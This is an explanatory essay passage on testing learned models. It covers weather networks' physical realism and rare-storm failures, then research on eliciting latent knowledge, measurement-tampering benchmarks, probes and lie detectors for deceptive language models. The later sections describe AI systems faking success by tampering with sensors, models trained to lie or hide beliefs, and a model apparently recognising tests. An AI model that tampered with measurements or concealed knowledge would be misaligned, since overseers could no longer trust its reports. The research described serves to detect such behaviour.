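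ECMWF has since moved from old data to live data, which arrive late or with gaps. Its prototype is a version of AIFS trained only on observations. It processes the latest 30 hours of observations before each forecast, according to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026).

Because forecasts can be checked so quickly, developers can find faults they could not have predicted from theory. Google's team noticed that WeatherNext 3 was unexpectedly bad at forecasting one measure of sunlight, and withheld those forecasts. The team also found large errors in the Andes and the Himalayas, where there are few weather stations, and reduced them by adding artificial station readings taken from the analysis. But scores from weather stations mostly measure how good a model is where there are stations.

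### Testing a model with invented weather

A model could score well by matching today's weather to similar past days, without having learned how the atmosphere works. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) tested this possibility on Pangu-Weather, a Huawei network trained on ERA5. Hakim and Masanam gave the network weather unlike anything in its training data and compared its response with textbook physics.

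They began with the average atmosphere for a season, which is much smoother than any real day. To hold it still, they subtracted the change the network would have made to it:

$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - \bigl(N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}\bigr)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average atmosphere, $x_t$ is the atmosphere at step $t$ and $N$ is the network's forecast. If $x_t$ equals $\bar{x}$, so does $x_{t+1}$, so any change must come from a disturbance that the researchers add. They expected a small local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevented it.

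Instead, the effects spread at realistic speeds. One experiment began with an area of low pressure about 5 km above the North Pacific and no wind around it. After an hour, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 metres a second. After three hours, the wind had doubled in speed and its direction had begun to turn clockwise. After six, it blew nearly along the lines of equal pressure. The Earth's rotation turns real winds in the same way.

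In another experiment, the researchers placed weak low-pressure systems over the tropical Atlantic in summer. Those less than about 5 hectopascals below normal did not intensify, while deeper ones grew rapidly into hurricanes. When they removed all the water vapour, a system that had previously grown soon died out. Real hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour, and nobody had programmed this into the network.

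The two other experiments, on tropical heating and on winter storms, also gave realistic results. This is good evidence that Pangu-Weather learned patterns that work beyond the days it trained on. But the agreement was mostly qualitative, because Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model.

Another test, of the butterfly effect, had a worse result. In real weather, tiny disturbances grow very fast at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig gave Pangu-Weather pairs of starting maps that differed slightly and measured how quickly the forecasts diverged. The network behaved much like physics-based models when the maps differed by about as much as the errors in real analyses, but the rapid early growth was missing when the differences were far smaller.

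This matters little for a daily forecast, because its starting map always has errors of the usual size. But a scientist who used the network to study how far ahead weather can be predicted would wrongly conclude that nearly perfect measurements would remove almost any limit. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting maps to improve its forecasts and obtained useful ones more than 30 days ahead, about twice the usual estimate of the limit. The atmosphere may be more predictable than people thought, but a network without a butterfly effect could produce the same result even if the atmosphere is not.

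The loss partly explains the missing growth of small disturbances. If a network predicts a thunderstorm 100 km from where it happens, the squared error counts the mistake twice, once at the predicted place and once at the real one. The network can lower its loss by smoothing away such details, which are where small disturbances grow fastest. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether the missing growth is a feature or a bug of accurate models. Newer models, including WeatherNext 3, are trained to produce a realistic range of possible forecasts instead of one best guess, and *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) examines the butterfly effect in such models.

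### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Hakim and Masanam's hurricanes resembled storms that Pangu-Weather had trained on. A harder test is whether a network can forecast a storm stronger than any it has trained on. Researchers call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but so rare that the records contain no example.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by removing storms from the training data. They trained five versions of the network FourCastNet on ERA5 maps from 1979 to 2015. One version received all the data. For another, they removed every map that contained a tropical cyclone of Category 3, 4 or 5, the three strongest classes, anywhere in the world. For others, they removed such storms from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific.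 They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The version trained without any strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. It did not extrapolate from the many weaker storms it had trained on. The versions trained without strong storms from one ocean did better in that ocean, apparently because they had learned from similar storms in the other.

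All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so a weather centre comparing their overall scores would have had no reason to prefer the one that could forecast the most dangerous storms. Years of daily checks would not have revealed the difference either, unless a Category 5 storm occurred or someone scored such storms separately.

Other work suggests that the problem affects real forecasts. In 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based model predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than several learned models, which tended to underestimate the records. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted tropical cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare storms that suddenly changed direction, such as Typhoon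 Khanun in 2023.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports more favourable results from tests of three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models beat ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This is strong evidence against the idea that learned models do well only in calm weather. It doesn't overturn Sun and colleagues' result, because the newer models had trained on strong cyclones.

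An event can also be unprecedented in one place but familiar elsewhere. In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai far more rain than any earlier storm there. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines how learned models forecast it. The paper uses "translocation" to mean applying what a model learned from similar storms in other regions. This is encouraging for a town facing its first severe flood, but it doesn't help with a storm that would set a world record.

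Learned models can also generate extreme storms. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the forecast's starting map that would make Fiona turn west, as Hurricane Sandy did. They found a version with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Such storms could be useful for emergency planning. But the search followed the network's gradients, as searches for adversarial examples do, so it may have found a weakness in the network instead of a possible storm. Someone should run the altered map through a physics-based model before a city plans for the result.

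### What GraphDOP learned about the atmosphere

Lean and colleagues looked for signs that GraphDOP had learned to separate the weather from the way instruments record it. They had the network predict what a satellite would record if it looked straight down everywhere. The effect of the viewing angle disappeared from the predictions, but the patterns of warm and cold air remained. GraphDOP also predicted the bright stripes that sunlight makes on the sea without treating them as clouds. Unlike the pneumonia networks, which had used traces of the scanner as a clue to the disease, GraphDOP seems to have learned which part of a reading comes from the instrument.

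In another experiment, the researchers trained a version whose only input was infrared readings from satellites that view one side of the Earth. It located a storm south of Iceland and estimated its central pressure quite accurately, although the satellites do not measure pressure. On the side the satellites could not see, its forecasts drifted towards average weather, which helps people see where not to trust them.

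The network also estimated high-altitude winds, but the researchers could not tell how. It may have tracked clouds from one image to the next, or recognised cloud patterns that usually occur with strong winds. They could start to find out which by giving it only a single image, so that it had no movement to track.

In *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) calculated how much each satellite reading affected forecasts of air pressure in Ireland during a storm in November 2022. The result is a kind of saliency map. For the one-day forecast, the most important readings came from just west of Ireland, where the storm was, and for the two- and three-day forecasts they came from farther west. These maps are more informative than a coloured patch on an ECG because meteorologists know that storms there usually arrive from the west. Still, the researchers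 call their account of how GraphDOP follows storms "arguably speculations".

### Where a track record is enough

AIFS produces four forecasts a day, or 1,460 a year, and people can compare each one with thousands of observations. If the forecasts were independent and a particular kind of failure did not occur for a year, the rule of three would put the rate of that failure below about one in 490. The real upper limit is higher because successive forecasts often cover the same storm, but the record grows every day and covers every season within a year.

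ECMWF also publishes the scores on its website, so national weather services can check how well AIFS does for the places and variables they care about. Hospitals seldom have scores like these for a neural network they are thinking of buying.

Forecasters can also compare AIFS with the IFS and treat a large disagreement as a warning. But the IFS is only partly independent. Dance (2025) points out that both start from an analysis produced by data assimilation, so an error in this starting map could make both forecasts wrong. Observation-only models would avoid that error, although they use many of the same instruments.

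AIFS also could not simply replace the IFS, because that physics-based system helps to produce AIFS's starting maps and much of its training data. Even an improvement to the IFS can cause a distribution shift, in which the network receives slightly different maps from those it was trained on. When ECMWF upgraded the IFS in May 2026, Google prepared WeatherNext 3 for the change by training it partly on test data from the new version.

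The daily record of forecasts provides little evidence of how well a model predicts the rarest events. If a storm of a certain strength strikes a region once a century on average, ten years of forecasts have only about a 10% chance of including one. Forecasters therefore have good reason to take a physics-based forecast of a record-breaking event seriously, even when a learned model with better average scores predicts something milder.

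Climate change affects daily forecasts less than it affects long-range projections. Developers can retrain a weather model every year and would see a gradual decline in its scores. But nobody can check a learned model's prediction of the climate of 2070 for more than 40 years. Researchers can train a model on cooler decades and test it on warmer ones, much as Sun and colleagues withheld the strongest storms from training, but they have no observations of a world several degrees warmer. Projections from physics-based climate models can't be checked any sooner, and these models include approximations, especially for clouds, that scientists fitted to the present climate. But their basic equations, such as the conservation of energy, will still hold in a warmer world, whereas a pattern that a network learned from the past may not.

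## When the sensors can be fooled and nobody can look for themselves

Some predictions can never be checked the way a forecast of the temperature in 2070 eventually can, because the only evidence of the outcome comes from a sensor that the machine can affect. If a company judges an automated power plant by its electricity meter, a plan that generates electricity and a plan that tampers with the meter can get the same score. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because a search that selects for a reading may find any way of producing it. For example, circuits meant to oscillate picked up radio signals instead.

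### The vault and the reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. They imagine a vault that holds a diamond and a camera, where an AI operates doors and other machinery too complicated for the owners. The AI's predictor uses the video so far to predict what the camera would show after a possible sequence of actions. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. That sequence might keep the diamond safe, but it might instead replace the diamond with a fake or feed the camera a false picture, because the video would look just as good.

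To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must account for the false picture somewhere in its calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a machine to report information of this kind, which it uses but does not output. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it was also right about harder ones.

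Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond's position and puts that into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. Their answers compare as follows:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Can people tell? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
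|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |
| A robber tapes a photograph over the lens, crookedly | A diamond, with the photograph's edge visible | Yes | No | No |
| A robber feeds the camera a perfect false picture | A diamond | No | No | Yes |

People can supply reliable labels only for the top three rows. If both reporters assign 99% probability to their answers, each has a loss of $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01, on each of those rows, so training has no basis for favoring the direct translator. The reporters would also tie on a held-out test of similar cases.

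Mistakes in the labels make things worse. Suppose one training case in 100 belongs in the bottom row, and people are fooled into labeling it "yes". The human simulator's average loss stays at 0.01, while the direct translator's rises to about 0.056 because it gave the true answer for that case.

### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a conceivable case where the method would produce the wrong reporter. One such case, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method.

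The builder might ask the person who planned the tampering to supply the labels. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and a trusted operator exploits one that the people watching never think to check. They would say the diamond is safe, but the operator knows about the tampering and labels the case correctly. A reporter that imitates the watchers now scores worse than the direct translator. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would match the operator's labels but still be wrong if the AI exploited physics that nobody knows.

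People could use AI assistants to help them learn that physics and then label harder cases. But training a network to predict something may take far less computation than finding an explanation people can follow. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this worry by comparing a system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The ECG network is some evidence for this worry, since cardiologists had been reading such traces for decades without noticing what the network detects.

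Builders could also penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a working model of human reasoning, while a direct translator only has to map the predictor's terms to human ones. But that mapping may have to grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the vault as atoms, the mapping has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. With a large enough predictor, the human simulator could be simpler than the direct translator.

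Penalizing computing time and checking the reporter's answers about similar cases for consistency held up better. Christiano and colleagues describe possible ways around both but don't consider those arguments conclusive.

### Whether the worst case will arise

Optimists reply that the bad reporter may never appear. Training on easy questions might produce honest answers to hard ones. Or people might rely for a while on weaker systems, whose work they can break into pieces and check, and use those systems to help solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues prepare for the worst case because a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution to the worst case exists at perhaps 50%.

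A counterexample in this game shows only that training could produce a human simulator. Whether it will is partly a question for experiments, as the optimists rightly say.

### Fake successes in four datasets

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) made the vault scenario testable. In its diamond dataset, each case is a short computer program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault. Three measurements then check the shine of the contents, their hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one case, the protector alters the shine and description measurements so that they always indicate a diamond. The robber then removes the diamond, but an equally hard rock remains, so the hardness measurement indicates a diamond too.

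The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements. They then tried to separate real successes from fake ones, using true answers only for a "trusted" set of simple cases without tampering. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the true answers to all cases, which gave an upper limit on how well a method could do.

| What the model had to judge | Measurements | AUC for predicting a measurement | Telling real successes from fakes |
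|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the diamond is still in the vault | Shine, hardness, description | 0.97 | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Whether an AI in a story really made its target profit | The bank's website, a call to the bank, transaction records | 0.92 | The best method beat the simple ones but was far below the ceiling |
| Whether a text met a condition that triggered certain edits | Three properties of the edited text | 0.84 | The best method beat the simple ones but was below the ceiling |
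| Whether a program is correct | Test cases | 0.77 | The simple methods did better than the new ones |

One of the better methods detects failed tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third does not, somebody has probably tried to fool all three. The researchers trained a probe, a simple model that takes a weighted sum of a network's activations, to recognise such contradictions, then used its score on cases where every measurement was positive. Another method removes the direction in the activations that best indicates whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on what is left.

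The results only partly support the optimists. On the stories, probes trained only on the trusted cases had AUCs well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fakes above real successes. Even for the diamonds, it is unclear how close the methods came to solving the task, because the paper's text says none came close to the ceiling, while its summary table lists four that did.

Roger and colleagues think tampering may still be easier to detect than other hidden information, because failed tampering can leave evidence. If someone hacks only one of two cameras, the pictures will disagree. When an honest attempt fails, all the measurements should be negative. They acknowledge that this argument is speculative. It also requires that there are several measurements and that tampering sometimes fails.

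### Wrong answers for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a question and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. On addition problems, for example, the model had to tell Bob that a sum was right if its first digit was one too high.

The researchers trained probes on activations from Alice's questions to predict whether a statement was true. On those questions, the model's output matched the truth, so a probe could learn to track either. On Bob's questions, where the two differed, probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output.

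In the hardest test, the researchers trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and used them on Bob's hardest. The best method had an AUC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers had 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers to Alice's hard questions had 0.87. The share of the gap recovered was therefore

$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx \frac{3}{4}$$

This is the best evidence here for the optimists, since training on easy cases did produce something like a direct translator. But Bob's errors followed simple rules the researchers had added to models that already represented the right answers, and nobody had trained those models to make their activations hard to read.

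Mallen and colleagues also built an alarm that needed no examples of wrong answers. It recorded the usual pattern of probe scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged cases that were far from it. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95. It did worst on three datasets where the models had not learned Bob's errors well, which suggests it was detecting more than the change of name from Alice to Bob.

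Researchers can sometimes recover information hidden in a model without examining its internals. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers recovered the word both by examining the model's activations and by methods that used only its outputs.

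Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a small model that had to judge whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time, although half of the conclusions did not follow. A probe on its activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96. But the model also gives each possible answer a score, and the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.89. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Most of the knowledge that seemed hidden was already in the output scores, but the model's cut-off was badly placed.

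The same comparison can also show when a model has no answer to extract. On a task that required following long paths through a grid, the probe and the output scores were both close to chance. The model had probably not worked out the answer, so even a better reporter could not have extracted it.

### Putting activations into words

A probe tests for one thing, which somebody has to choose in advance. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a more flexible tool, a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. Training it requires questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction said.

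Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without known answers. One language model turns an activation $h$ into a short English description, and another turns the description back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Training rewards descriptions from which the second model can rebuild the original. The researchers measure success as

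$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time would score 0 and perfect rebuilding would score 1. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions sometimes indicated that Anthropic's model Claude was treating a conversation as a test, even though Claude had not said so. Nobody can check this directly, but the researchers found such descriptions more often in tests than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions were right. However, the descriptions also contain false details, such as the name of a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty.

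*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested descriptions of a model's activations on questions with known answers. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, had to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. It usually did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, so the descriptions brought out information it could not report directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, which left less for descriptions to add. Longer training made it easier to rebuild the activations from the descriptions but made the descriptions less useful on some tests, perhaps because the details that help most with rebuilding aren't always the ones an investigator needs.

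### Where detection stands

Researchers can score a lie detector only if they know which statements are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. For example, a model trained to give a false answer may have learned only to produce those words, without representing them as false.

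In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to fix this by training 13 models whose hidden beliefs showed up in their answers to other requests. Some assumed that the user was a woman. One of these used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French, but when asked directly, it answered that it had no information about the user's gender.

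The study reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. Two kinds of probe and a classifier based on follow-up questions scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on models told to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

Part of the fall came from the cut-offs. One probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, with an AUC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.52 because the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary text and it did not suit the new cases. The ECG network had a similar problem when its Swedish cut-off flagged far too many Americans.

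A language model that read the suspects' written reasoning scored highest, at 0.82. This score is inflated because the researchers kept only responses in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may help an investigation but cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

Later work gives no reason to revise that. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who give false answers. It reports failures and spurious correlations, the same problem as shortcuts in medical images. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that a probe can be nearly perfect on data like its training data and worse than guessing on other data.

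### Models that do not use words

The methods that do best on language models depend heavily on words. The judge in the British study read written reasoning. *The Geometry of Lies* describes a recent competition in which the winner among methods with internal access used the suspect model's judgement of its own transcript. A network that predicts voltages or microwave readings writes no reasoning and cannot judge a transcript.

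Probes are easier to transfer, because every neural network has activations. Engineers could cover a camera, heat a thermometer or replay old footage, and train a probe to recognise these staged cases. They would have to hope that it also detected tampering nobody had staged. Mallen and colleagues tested the same step from easy cases to hard ones, but they had a record of the right answers, which the engineers would lack.

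There is some reason to expect it to work less well on models trained only on sensor data. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including text about diamonds and theft. A model trained only on sensor data needs to represent whatever helps it predict the next reading, which may not correspond to anything people have a word for. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. The mismatch can be partial. For example, the weather model GraphDOP could estimate a storm's central pressure from infrared readings. People could check that estimate because weather stations measure pressure, but the owners of the vault have only the camera.

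Turning a sensor model's activations into English would be harder still. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started both halves of their system as copies of the model they were studying, which could already write, and then trained them on summaries of the text that had produced each activation. An ECG network can't write, and nobody can summarise the imperceptible part of a trace. Researchers could try training a separate language model for the task, but the training rewards rebuilding the activation, so a description need not mean what a reader would take it to mean. The two halves might encode a pattern that has no human name as a string of familiar words, which would mislead anyone who read it.

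A description might also leave the pattern out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots in which an oracle can fail to mention particular concepts that are present in the activations. Sparse autoencoders only postpone the problem because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes, people still have to name the features afterwards.

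How much it matters that a concept has no name depends on the question. The owner of the vault needs to know only whether the diamond is there, not how the predictor represents a false picture. But a cardiologist who wants to know what the ECG network detects is asking about the unnamed concept itself.

Two of the methods need no names. An alarm for unusual activations could work on any network, but it might flag a new scanner or a record-breaking storm as readily as tampering. Looking for contradictions between sensors is more specific. Engineers could add instruments that work on different principles, such as a scale under the diamond and a camera above it, so that a plan would have to fool both. But if every attempt fooled all the sensors, engineers would learn little about tampering from contradictions.
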